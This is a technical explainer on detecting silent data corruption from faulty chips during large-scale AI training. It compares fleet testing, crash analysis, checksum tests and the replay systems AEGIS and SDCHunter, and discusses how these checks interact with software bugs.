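If one chip in a thousand is faulty, a training job on 16,384 GPUs would include about 16 faulty ones. Meta trained Llama 3 on that many GPUs, and SDC caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). That was six interruptions in 54 days, or one every nine days. Google expected a similar rate on its own TPU chips, with SDC affecting training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models.

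The share was higher in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, to numerical problems and SDC. All 37 came from seven servers, but finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those parameters.

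### Why testing once is not enough

A chip goes through several rounds of tests before it does real work. The manufacturer can spend only minutes on each chip. The company that assembles the servers into racks typically tests them for a few days to a week. In a stage called burn-in, the operator then runs demanding programs on them for a few hours to a couple of days.

Burn-in, the testing done before deployment, finds only a minority of the bad chips. On one widely used Google server platform, a few days of burn-in caught 12% of the machines that Google eventually identified as defective. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that burn-in at ByteDance caught 25% of the GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption (SDC).

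Tests can miss a faulty chip because it gets most calculations right. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a processor that computes 3 × 5 correctly but returns 10 for 3 × 4, so only a test that includes 3 × 4 will expose it. Whether a chip makes an error can also depend on its voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age. In one experiment, Meta's engineers repeated the same calculation on a device once a day, and the calculation first failed after six months.

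Many faulty chips also make errors only rarely. Google added checks to thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of their running time, and counted the errors from accelerators it knew to be defective. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 45 days. If errors arrive at random at that rate, a day-long test has about a 2% chance of exposing the chip, and a week-long test about 14%. Mitra and colleagues call such errors frequent, and they are compared with errors caused by radiation, but a two-day burn-in would probably miss them.

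Purpose-built tests don't necessarily trigger errors much more often. When Google ran a large set of them on CPUs known to cause silent data corruption, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours. Burn-in mostly catches chips with error rates far above the median.

### Testing machines in service

Meta therefore keeps testing machines for as long as it uses them. Its first tool, Fleetscanner, tests servers during maintenance. When a server needs a software upgrade or a repair, Meta moves the live work elsewhere, and Fleetscanner runs several minutes of calculations with known answers. If the server gets one wrong, Meta quarantines it for further study.

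This adds little disruption, but the wait between tests can be long. According to Meta (2022), each machine went through this testing once every 180 days on average. By 2025, Meta had shortened the cycle to 45 to 60 days for the whole fleet. On this schedule, a chip that becomes faulty at a random time between tests stays in use for another three to four weeks, on average, before its next test. The 54-day Llama 3 run could have fitted almost entirely between two tests.

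Meta's second tool, Ripple, tests machines while they run live workloads. Each test lasts at most a few hundred milliseconds, so the machine can stay in service. The tests can slow down other programs, so Meta had to measure the effect on each type of workload before deciding how much testing that type could tolerate. With Ripple, engineers who discover a new kind of fault can check the entire fleet for it within a couple of weeks.

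Dixit and colleagues compared the tools on a large group of defects in one family of CPUs.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 68 million in about three years | 2.5 billion a month |
| Testing time | 4 billion machine-seconds in about three years | 100 million machine-seconds a month |
| Share of detected faults it could find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool could find | 23% | 7% |

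Both tools could find the remaining 70% of faults, but Ripple took about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Fleetscanner found another 23% that Ripple missed because its tests were longer and more intrusive. The 7% that only Ripple found appeared when a processor switched rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work, which a long uninterrupted test doesn't reproduce.

These percentages are shares of the faults that at least one of the two tools detected, so they add up to 100% no matter how many faults both tools missed. They also cover only one CPU family, so they are not estimates of how well either tool would do on GPUs, and Meta expects the split to vary with the type of defect.

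The comparison of testing time is also uncertain. Dixit and colleagues say Ripple needs much less, but the other method's 4 billion seconds over three years is about 110 million a month, roughly the same as the 100 million listed for Ripple in the table. Meta's blog post describes that 100 million as Ripple's total so far in one place and as a monthly amount in another. Ripple's clearer advantage is that its tests don't keep a machine out of service.

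Google also tests machines while they work. According to *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes one of its test programs, the scheduler reserves four processor cores on a machine for up to two minutes and eventually covers every core. Google tests only a few machines in each cluster at a time, which keeps testing below a set share of the fleet's capacity.

Operators can't easily tell when such testing has found every faulty chip. At Google, new detections would fall over time, making the tests look comprehensive, until a different set of tests would expose many more bad chips. *ITHICA* (2026) instead improves existing CPU test programs by adding checks on individual instructions, and finds 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks. But it detects only inconsistent errors, so a chip that gives the same wrong answer every time can pass.

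### Finding faulty chips from crashes

A defective chip that sometimes returns wrong numbers often crashes programs as well. If one processor core is bad, the crashes tend to occur on that core, whatever program it is running.

Based on this idea, Google suspects a core if, within 30 days, the machine's operating-system kernel has crashed at least five times, at least 80% of the crashes were on that core, and they occurred in at least three different functions. On a processor with 64 cores, the chance that four or more of five randomly placed crashes fall on the same core is about 1 in 50,000. The rule requires different functions because a software bug would usually crash the same function repeatedly.

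Google then tests the suspected processors intensively. In more than 70% of cases the core did produce silent errors, in fewer than 10% the engineers found none, and the rest remained undecided. This is a good result for a method that uses existing records and takes machines out of service only when there is reason to suspect them.

Meta's Hardware Sentinel looks for exceptions (the signals a processor raises when a program does something invalid) that are concentrated on particular cores. Meta reports that the system outperforms testing-based methods by 41% across different chips, applications and data centres, though the company's summary doesn't explain exactly what the 41% measures.

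Google's figures also show how much crash records can add to testing. The table groups the defective machines on the server platform mentioned above by the stage at which Google found them. Each row counts only machines that the earlier stages missed.

| How Google found the machine | Share | Per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Testing after deployment | 29% | 1,099 |
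| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

The 49% overstates how well this method finds silent errors, because the table covers every kind of defective machine, including chips that crash constantly and are easy to find this way. The method cannot detect a chip that never causes a crash. It also did poorly on GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues applied Hardware Sentinel to ByteDance's faulty GPUs, it detected 17.5% of them.

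### What ByteDance's faulty GPUs had in common

Most published detail about faulty chips concerns CPUs. Zheng and colleagues instead studied 23 GPUs with confirmed SDC from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed offline tests built from the company's training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted real training jobs.

The disruption often looked like a software bug. In one job, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens among parts of the model. This left two arrays with mismatched sizes, and the program stopped at a later line of code that was correct. In cases like this, engineers started with the code and could spend days or weeks on it before suspecting the hardware.

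Burn-in had found 25% of ByteDance's confirmed cases. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% more within six months, and 40% after around a year. (The confirmed cases are apparently a larger group than the 23, since 25% of 23 is not a whole number.) Zheng and colleagues conclude that the GPUs wore out. The vendor's analysis supports this and suggests that repeated heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU began making errors, its error rate usually rose.

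But a fault may begin before anyone finds it, and a GPU that makes very few errors may have been faulty from the start. Google has better evidence that chips deteriorate, because 29% of the defective chips it returned to vendors for analysis failed tests they had passed at the factory. The vendors couldn't reproduce any fault in another 36%. These percentages may not apply to defective chips in general, because Google returned fewer than 10% of them and chose the ones that seemed most informative.

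Some of ByteDance's late cases are probably due to ageing, and others to slow discovery. Either way, an operator has to keep testing for at least a year.

The faults also affected only certain kinds of computation. Only four of the 23 GPUs made their first detected error in an ordinary matrix multiplication. Another four did so in a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only some of the model's weights, and three did so in flash attention. The first errors on the other 12 were spread over six kinds of kernel, including normalisation and means.

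Zheng and colleagues took four GPUs with matrix-multiplication faults and tested them in several number formats. Three gave wrong results in fp32 and three in fp64, with two failing in both. All four were correct in bf16 and fp16, so they would have passed even a day-long stress test that multiplied only bf16 matrices.

The researchers suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger, which is plausible but hard to establish with four GPUs. One GPU made fp32 errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001.

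None of this showed up in the usual monitoring. Temperatures, clock speeds and performance counters looked the same as on healthy GPUs, and the number of memory errors was unrelated to the number of wrong results. Error-correcting memory can detect a bit that changes in storage, but if the arithmetic circuits produce a wrong number, the memory stores it without detecting an error.

To measure how often each GPU failed, ByteDance replayed the workload that had raised the alarm and counted the replays that produced a wrong tensor. The rate ranged from 100% down to $10^{-6}$%, or one replay in 100 million. At the lowest rate, even a test that replays the same workload would need about 70 million replays for a 50% chance of seeing an error. No test of fixed length can reliably catch GPUs at both extremes, and passing one is weak evidence that a GPU has no rare fault.

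### Two detection rates for the same company

Operators usually start by running the chip vendor's own diagnostic program on a suspect GPU. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's EUD diagnostic finds only 70% of faulty GPUs in production and sometimes raises false alarms. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report that synthetic tests miss more than 60%.

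| Test | Share of faulty GPUs found |
|---|---|
| EUD, in Wan and colleagues | 70% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools, in Zheng and colleagues | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, which repeats large matrix multiplications | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs that make errors visible | 37.5% |

GPU-Burn's low score makes sense because most of the GPUs in the close study first failed in other operations. The gap between 70% and 30% is harder to explain, since both figures are for diagnostic tools at the same company. The two papers may describe tests of different programs, or of the same program with different settings and running times.

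The way ByteDance selects GPUs for study could also explain much of it. When a job behaves suspiciously, engineers first use SDCHunter, the company's replay system, to trace the problem to particular GPUs. They then run the hardware tools on those GPUs, and any that fail go straight to repair. To confirm SDC in the GPUs that pass, engineers replay the original workload on them many more times. The confirmed group will therefore contain few GPUs that the hardware tools detect easily.

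Suppose a fleet has 100 faulty GPUs and the vendor's tool finds 57 of them when engineers first run it. Engineers later confirm the other 43 by repeated replay, and by then the tool can detect 13 of those because their faults have worsened. The tool has found 30% of the 43 but 70% of the original 100 (57 plus 13), so both published figures could be correct for a single tool. These numbers are invented to fit the published figures, and neither paper gives enough detail to confirm that this happened.

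The lower figure is more relevant to silent errors, because it describes GPUs with confirmed SDC. The 70% may include many GPUs with more obvious faults. Both figures are probably too high, since neither can include faulty GPUs that no method has found. Kambli's *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs* similarly warns customers of the cloud company Crusoe that a clean result from Nvidia's standard diagnostic doesn't rule out SDC.

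### More thorough tests

Chip makers are trying to bring the scan test, a more systematic factory test, into the data centre. Special circuits load a known pattern of bits into the chip's internal storage cells, let the logic run, and read out the result. Engineers can calculate which parts of the circuit a set of patterns exercises, but they can't easily do this for an ordinary program.

Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have all built scan tests that work on installed chips. One published design adds about 1% to the chip's area and power use and slows programs by about 3% when it runs alongside them. Mitra and colleagues consider this approach promising but want better test patterns and a wider range of voltages and clock speeds. These improvements seem necessary, because the chips now causing trouble have already passed scan tests at the factory.

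Companies that train AI models test GPUs with real training code. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers ran more than eight hours of offline stress tests before they located an intermittent GPU fault that affected only certain data types. Meta runs a short, fully repeatable training program on individual servers and looks for servers whose saved model differs from those of the others.

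To make the program repeatable, Meta's engineers switch off the optimisations in flash attention and force Nvidia's neural-network library to use deterministic algorithms. The test therefore runs somewhat different kernels from normal training, and could miss a chip that fails only when running the faster kernels. At ByteDance, three of the 23 GPUs first failed in flash attention.

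## How are faulty chips caught while training continues?

A faulty chip can pass every offline test and still miscalculate on the particular numbers in a training run. Running every calculation on two chips and comparing the results would expose most such faults, but it would double the computation. Some lighter checks test a large calculation against a simple algebraic rule, or compare results that training computes twice anyway. Others rerun part of the job only after a sign of trouble.

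### The checksum test

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which a chip can check far more cheaply than it can repeat. Suppose a chip multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, to get $C$. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n$ ones, so that multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. If $C$ is correct, then

$$C\mathbf{1} = (AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The left side adds up each row of the product $C$. The right side adds up each row of $B$ and multiplies $A$ by the resulting column, without using $C$. If the two sides differ, something has gone wrong.

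Computing $C$ takes about $2n^3$ operations. The check takes about $4n^2$: $n^2$ for each of the two sets of row sums, and $2n^2$ to multiply $A$ by a column. For $n = 4{,}096$, the check needs 1/2,048 as much arithmetic. The saving in time is smaller because the chip also has to read the matrices from memory, which is slow compared with arithmetic.

Here is a small example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}.$$

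The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, so the entries on the right side are $1 \times 11 + 2 \times 15 = 41$ and $3 \times 11 + 4 \times 15 = 93$. The rows of the correct product also add up to 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97, and the check detects the error because 97 differs from 93 by 4.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how a second set of sums can also locate the error. In these sums, the first entry in each row is multiplied by 1, the second by 2, and so on. In the example, the second row should give $43 + 2 \times 50 = 143$, but the faulty product gives 151. Dividing this difference of 8 by the earlier difference of 4 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it. This works only if the row has just one error.

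### Freivalds' random version

Row sums miss errors that cancel. If the chip returns 47 and 46 in the second row instead of 43 and 50, the row still adds up to 93. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed replacing the column of ones with a random column $r$, in which each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and comparing $Cr$ with $A(Br)$.

To see how often this fails, let $D = C - AB$ be the error in the product. The test misses the error only if $Dr = 0$. If the product is wrong, at least one row of $D$ contains an entry $d_j$ that isn't zero, and a miss requires that row to satisfy

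$$d_j r_j + \sum_{i \neq j} d_i r_i = 0.$$

At most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ can make this total zero, whatever the other random entries are. The chance that one trial misses the error is therefore at most 1/2. The chance that $k$ trials all miss it, each using a new random column, is at most $2^{-k}$, which is below one in a million for 20 trials.

In the example, the errors in the second row are 4 and −4. The random columns (0, 0) and (1, 1) miss them, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) catch them, so the chance of a miss is exactly 1/2. For a single wrong entry, the column of ones is better, because it always includes that entry and a random column leaves it out half the time. But the guarantee of Freivalds' test covers every pattern of errors, provided the errors don't depend on the random column.

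### What rounding does to the test

Both tests assume exact arithmetic. On a GPU, the two sides almost never match exactly, even when the chip is healthy, so each test needs a tolerance. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) explains why the classical formula for this tolerance fails in low precision. The formula assumes that the number of products in each sum, multiplied by machine epsilon, is at most 0.01. With 4,096 products, the result is 0.0005 in fp32 but 32 in bf16.

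Khosla measured the normal differences instead, using 20,000 correct products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 on one type of Nvidia GPU. Khosla used these differences to estimate a threshold that only one correct product in a million would exceed, then flipped bits in the output and counted how many errors the test caught.

| Bits flipped | Effect on the number | Caught, one flip | Caught, four flips |
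|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Reverses the sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper four exponent bits | Changes it by a factor of 65,536 or more | 83% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | Changes it by a factor of 2 to 256 | 69% | 98% |
| Upper four fraction bits | Changes it by about 3% to 49% | 5% | 12% |
| Lowest three fraction bits | Changes it by about 0.4% to 3% | 0% | 0% |

The test misses some errors because rounding errors add up. With Khosla's inputs, a typical entry of $C$ has a magnitude of about 21. Rounding changes each entry by a fraction of a percent, but over a row of 4,096 entries the errors typically add up to about 2.3. To keep false alarms rare, the threshold has to allow a difference of about 13, so the test reliably detects an error in a single entry only if the error is more than half the size of a typical entry. It can even miss a flipped exponent bit, because a flip that shrinks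 an entry almost to zero changes the row sum by no more than the entry's original size.

Freivalds' test has the same problem. If an error is smaller than the tolerance, new random columns will keep missing it, so the $2^{-k}$ guarantee no longer holds.

The test can also miss errors because of how it computes or compares the sums. An early version of Khosla's test added up the whole matrix instead of each row and missed all 1,800 sets of sign and fraction flips. Another version missed some of the worst errors because they turned the difference between the sums into NaN. The comparison "NaN > threshold" is false, so the program has to check for NaN separately.

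Results on real faulty hardware have been worse. Khosla cites an earlier test, run in fp32, that flagged almost nothing on 14 of 15 faulty nodes from a cloud provider. The errors may have been too small to detect, or may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, the only operation this kind of checksum covers.

Computing the checksum earlier in the kernel avoids much of the rounding problem. The GPU's matrix circuits normally take bf16 inputs but keep their running sums in about fp32 precision, and they round to bf16 only at the end. Gao and colleagues calculate that checking the sums before this rounding makes the test about 1,000 times more sensitive. However, programmers have to build the check into the matrix-multiplication kernel, and the version for Huawei's Ascend chips added 12% to the running time on average.

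### How AEGIS checks a training step

ByteDance and Tsinghua University built AEGIS, a system that uses such checksums during real training (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). Quick checks during the training step flag suspicious calculations, and a slower process later confirms or dismisses each suspicion. The program has to be deterministic, so that a healthy GPU repeating a calculation always gets the same bits.

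For matrix multiplication, AEGIS adds up the rows of the product while they are still in fp32. Lei and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors of different sizes. The fp32 checksums caught nearly all errors as large as the median difference between the two sides of the check in normal operation. Checksums of the rounded bf16 outputs did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. These bf16 checksums never located a faulty chip during the deployment.

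AEGIS sets its tolerance from recent measurements, because normal rounding differences change slowly during training. When a difference exceeds the tolerance, AEGIS flags the calculation and temporarily raises the tolerance, for example by doubling it. After a period without flags, it lowers the tolerance again. Raising the tolerance limits how many calculations AEGIS has to repeat, but frequent errors from a chip can then make that chip's later errors harder to detect.

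Attention has a checksum of its own. In the backward pass, the gradient for the value vectors is $dV = P^{\mathsf T} dO$, where $P$ holds the attention weights and $dO$ is the gradient for the output. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so

$$\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} dV = \mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} P^{\mathsf T} dO = \mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} dO.$$

Each column of $dV$ must have the same total as the matching column of $dO$. Suppose two tokens have attention weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), and one column of $dO$ contains 3 and 5. The matching column of $dV$ contains $0.5 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2.5$ and $0.5 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.5$, so both columns add up to 8.

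This comparison covers several calculations. If a chip makes a mistake recomputing the scores, or saved the wrong softmax total earlier, the weights in a row will usually no longer add up to 1 and the totals will differ. But if a query was corrupted before both the forward and backward passes read it, the weights still add up to 1 and the check passes.

AEGIS's other method checks results that training computes twice. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, as flash attention does with its scores. A healthy, deterministic GPU gets the same bits both times, so AEGIS stores an XOR fingerprint of the first result, like those OpGuard uses, and compares it with a fingerprint of the second. Any mismatch is an error. The method needs no algebra and works for normalisation and other operations as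 well as matrix multiplication.

When the program recomputes a chain of operations, AEGIS fingerprints only the last one. An error anywhere in the chain usually changes the final result. Lei and colleagues argue that it must, but later rounding can remove a small error, and an operation such as ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which hides any error that changed one negative number into another.

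### Confirming an error in idle time

A suspicious checksum could come from ordinary rounding, so AEGIS repeats the calculation and compares the bits. Storing whole matrices for this would take too much memory, so for most multiplications AEGIS keeps only the row of $A$ with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of $C$. It doesn't have to copy $B$, which contains the model's weights and stays in memory. For the gradients of the weights, neither input stays in memory, so AEGIS saves one row, one column and the corresponding output.

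AEGIS repeats most suspicious calculations when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Large training jobs split a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, and each stage regularly has to wait for data from its neighbours. AEGIS uses these waits, and it reserves a little time at the end of each step for any calculations that remain. If it confirms an error, engineers can remove the faulty GPU and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

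A separate warning system compares GPUs that perform the same operation on different data. It looks for a checksum difference far above the 90th percentile for those GPUs, such as a million times higher. The system produced 21 warnings during the deployment. Eleven came from GPUs that engineers later confirmed as faulty, and six came from one GPU in which offline tests found no fault. Three of the other four came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

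### What AEGIS found and what it may have missed

During 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, AEGIS identified 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs. For a job with 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days, similar to the rates Meta and Google have reported. Only three of the 18 caused an obvious failure such as a NaN loss. AEGIS found 12 incidents by comparing repeated calculations and six through checksums and their warnings. Thirteen incidents came in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed faulty GPUs.

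In one case, a number stored during the forward pass had a flipped bit when the backward pass read it, and the GPU's error-correcting memory did not report the change. Another GPU passed every offline test immediately after a restart, then failed again a month later.

AEGIS added 0.86% to the running time of jobs with around 10,000 GPUs, an overhead it kept low by applying the checksums to only a sample of operations. Without sampling, it added an average of about 1.6% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, or 2.4% when the checks also covered the weight gradients. Sampling can miss a single error, but AEGIS has more chances to catch a chip that keeps making them.

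AEGIS caught 13 of the 14 GPUs known to be faulty during the deployment, or 93%. Other methods found the last one, which had made its error outside the main layers of the model, where AEGIS has no checks. The true detection rate could be much lower, because engineers' searches for missed faults could also overlook them. Engineers repeated whole jobs and compared the losses, which can miss small errors. They also investigated crashes and NaNs, but only three of the 18 incidents AEGIS caught had caused failures that obvious. If the same share of missed incidents were obvious, one obvious miss would suggest about six misses in total, and AEGIS would have caught 18 of 24 incidents, or 75%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one case.

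In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues ran a training task ten times on each of eight machines that had previously produced silent errors. All eight had already passed offline screening. AEGIS detected all eight, while the vendor's diagnostic detected two. But AEGIS had previously found at least one of the eight machines, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that AEGIS never detects.

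AEGIS would probably miss a GPU that makes exactly the same mistake every time. Its two results would match, so comparing repeated calculations wouldn't reveal the error. A checksum could still flag it, but AEGIS appears to repeat the calculation on the same GPU, in which case it would dismiss the alarm. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they saw was intermittent. This may partly reflect which errors AEGIS can confirm, since some of the faulty GPUs Zheng and colleagues studied gave wrong results on every replay.

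The paper also gives an error rate of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for one GPU. Lei and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw three kinds of wrong number: values near zero, large values with the wrong sign, and infinity. The rate is probably the share of individual output numbers that were wrong. It can't be the share of runs, because even one bad run in 920,000 is about $10^{-6}$, which is about 500 times higher. If each run produced a million numbers, the rate would mean about 1,840 wrong numbers in total, but these could have come from a few bad runs or from many. An operator therefore can't use the rate to work out how often the GPU would spoil a training step. It is more useful to know that one of 50 identical training runs of a small model on that GPU had a visibly different loss.

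### Replaying a job after an alert

SDCHunter, ByteDance's replay system, starts only after a suspicious event, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the loss. It then reruns the same part of the job with the same model and data.

A large job normally has many groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the training text. SDCHunter divides these groups into two halves and gives both halves the same text, so healthy hardware should produce identical bits in each. It hashes the data that passes from one stage of the model to the next and compares the hashes between the two halves. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines.

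Checking only at the boundaries between stages adds about 3% to the running time, and added less than 4% in all of Zheng and colleagues' tests. In a separate comparison, hashing every layer's results added 37%, and hashing every kernel's output added 684%. Detailed recording can also hide the fault. Two faulty GPUs made fewer errors when the researchers recorded more data on them, probably because the recording changed the timing of the work.

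SDCHunter usually finds the suspicious group in fewer than 100 training steps. Engineers remove that group, and training resumes on the other machines within an hour. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time comparing every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the kernel and the GPU, usually within another hour.

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter has dealt with 40 incidents, and elsewhere they give 40 as the number of faulty GPUs. In an experiment with artificial errors, it detected 91% of the faults, after three steps on average. Watching the loss or the gradient norm caught only 16% or 17%, and took more than 100 steps on average. The paper also reports that SDCHunter found all the confirmed faulty GPUs in production, but this is not an independent test, because engineers used SDCHunter to confirm faults.

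A replay can miss a rare error. If a GPU makes an error in one step in 10,000, a 100-step replay has about a 1% chance of including one. A replay also starts only after an alert, so it can't catch a faulty GPU that never causes one. Some of the 15 AEGIS incidents without an obvious failure might have caused a suspicious jump in the loss, but others probably did not.

ByteRobust, another ByteDance system, uses replay as a last resort. After a NaN loss, it first runs standard hardware diagnostics, then has every machine run the same training step and compares the results bit by bit. Next, it restarts the job and undoes recent code changes. If the problem continues, it replays the job on small groups of machines, grouped in two different ways.

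Wan and colleagues illustrate the method with 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by taking every sixth one, and the group containing machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so it must be the faulty one.

ByteRobust's method needs just two rounds of replays, but it works only if a single machine is faulty and the fault appears in both rounds. If each round has a 50% chance of triggering the fault, the method succeeds a quarter of the time. ByteRobust also uses fewer layers for the replay, which saves computing but could remove the conditions that trigger the error. SDCHunter therefore keeps the full model, and it identifies a particular GPU rather than a machine. For an error that appears once in 10,000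 steps, Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding the GPU with ByteRobust's approach would take as much computing as training about three complete models. In 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures needed this kind of replay.

Companies can also compare copies of a model without replaying anything. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the Laguna language models, describes hashing the weights at regular intervals to check that all copies are still identical. The developers consider these checks important, and in one run they traced gradient norms of about a million to a single faulty machine. But the hashes still match if a GPU computes a wrong gradient before the GPUs average their gradients, because every copy then receives the same wrong average. The check therefore mainly catches errors during or after the averaging.

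### The cost of deterministic training

AEGIS, SDCHunter and similar systems work only if healthy GPUs produce identical bits, so the training program has to add numbers in a fixed order, both within kernels and when GPUs communicate. The software that adds up gradients across a cluster normally changes its method when a network connection slows down or fails, which changes the order of the additions. ByteDance therefore fixes the method in advance, even during normal training.

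Adding in a fixed order slows most kernels only slightly. The main exception is the backward pass of flash attention, where the deterministic version has cores add their results one at a time in a fixed order instead of using atomic adds. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen et al., 2026) found that this reduces the throughput of FlashAttention-3's backward pass by up to 37.9%, which means it takes up to 61% longer. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 take 24% and 19% longer, respectively.

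These percentages apply to one kernel, not a whole training step. If the kernel accounts for 10% of the step, a 24% slowdown makes the step 2.4% longer. Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by changing the order in which the cores do their work, which made the deterministic kernel up to 1.28 times faster and a complete layer about 5% faster on average. The waiting had therefore been slowing the layer by at least that much in their tests. *FoldAttention* uses a kernel whose result doesn't depend on the order of the additions, and reports that the time for a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter model is within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Three 2,000-step runs with this kernel ended with identical weights.

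Zheng and colleagues measured an even smaller slowdown at ByteDance, where the time per step differed by less than 0.01% and debugging time fell by 70%. They don't explain how they avoided the slowdown in attention, but ByteDance writes its own deterministic kernels, and some of its employees worked on *DASH*. A company that only switches on the deterministic mode of a standard attention kernel would probably train a few percent slower.

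## Which hardware checks would also catch wrong code, and at what cost?

Most checks for faulty chips compare two results that should be identical. A faulty chip's results differ from those of healthy chips, and often change when it repeats a calculation, but a deterministic bug produces the same wrong answer on every chip and in every replay. For example, if a mean kernel with a bf16 running sum returns 0.5 instead of 1 for a row of 512 ones, it will do so on every healthy GPU.

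Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter on this difference. It runs the same code on a suspect GPU and a healthy one, and they attribute any mismatch to the hardware. This is reasonable if the code is deterministic, but matching results are no evidence that the code is right.

### What each kind of check would catch

Few researchers have tried hardware checks on faulty code, so most of the entries in this table are inferences from how the checks work.

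| Check | Faulty chip | Deterministic bug | Race | Loss of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet tests with known answers | Often | No, unless the tests include the kernel | Rarely | No, unless the tests include the kernel |
| Comparing replicas | Yes, if it affects only one | Only if the bug treats GPUs differently | Yes, if it strikes only one | No |
| Replaying the same code | If the fault is intermittent or the replay uses another chip | No | Often | No |
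| Checksum test | If the error exceeds the tolerance | If the error exceeds the tolerance | If the error exceeds the tolerance | Sometimes |
| Comparing results that training computes twice | If the fault is intermittent | Only if different code computes each result | Often | Only if different code computes each result |
| Invariants | If the error breaks a rule | If the error breaks a rule | If the error breaks a rule | Sometimes |
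| Comparison with an independent reference | Yes | Yes | If it strikes during the check | If the tolerance is tight enough |

Fleet tests run fixed programs, so they can't expose a bug in a kernel they don't include. A company could add its training kernels to the tests, but engineers would need to calculate the expected answers separately. If they instead ran a buggy kernel on a healthy machine and recorded its output, such as 0.5 for the mean of 512 ones, every machine would pass. Checked against the correct mean of 1, calculated separately in fp64, every machine would fail, which points to the code rather than the hardware.

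Comparing replicas can expose a bug that makes GPUs behave differently. Comparing hashes of the copied weights would have revealed the BLOOM bug, which clipped some gradients on only one of the GPUs that shared a model. SDCHunter probably would have missed it, because it compares complete copies of the model, and the bug damaged every copy in the same way.

Replay is good at catching races, because a race can change its result from one run to the next. It can also catch some memory errors. Lei and colleagues report one software bug that AEGIS caught during its deployment at ByteDance. The training framework read invalid input data, which made a kernel write outside its memory, and the fingerprints from two runs of the same calculation no longer matched. The stray write presumably damaged only one of the two runs. AEGIS found 18 hardware incidents over the same period, but that doesn't mean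 faulty chips are more common than wrong code, since AEGIS can't confirm a bug that affects both runs equally.

A race can also lead engineers to remove a healthy GPU, because it produces the same kind of mismatch as a hardware fault. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same saved model. The loss spiked in at least six runs, at different steps, while at least two ran normally. The engineers suspected the hardware, since a code error would typically cause a failure at the same step each time, and they tested the machines individually to confirm it. They needed these tests because a race would also have caused failures at different steps. A hardware fault keeps returning on the same GPU, whereas a race can occur on any GPU that runs the kernel.

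Recording can hide a race condition. When Zhou and colleagues made OpGuard synchronise the GPUs each time it recorded, 4 of their 20 bugs stopped appearing. OpGuard was designed to find bugs in code, but it also has a mode for finding faulty chips, which checks fingerprints only where GPUs exchange data. That mode found 21 faulty machines that had passed the vendors' health checks.

When training computes a result twice, it usually runs the same kernel both times, so a deterministic bug gives matching fingerprints. Flash attention is an exception because its forward and backward passes are separate kernels that both compute the scores, and AEGIS compares the two sets. If an AI system rewrote the forward kernel and got the scores wrong, the fingerprints would differ. They would also differ if the new kernel only added numbers in another order, so engineers would have to investigate the mismatch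 before calling it a bug.

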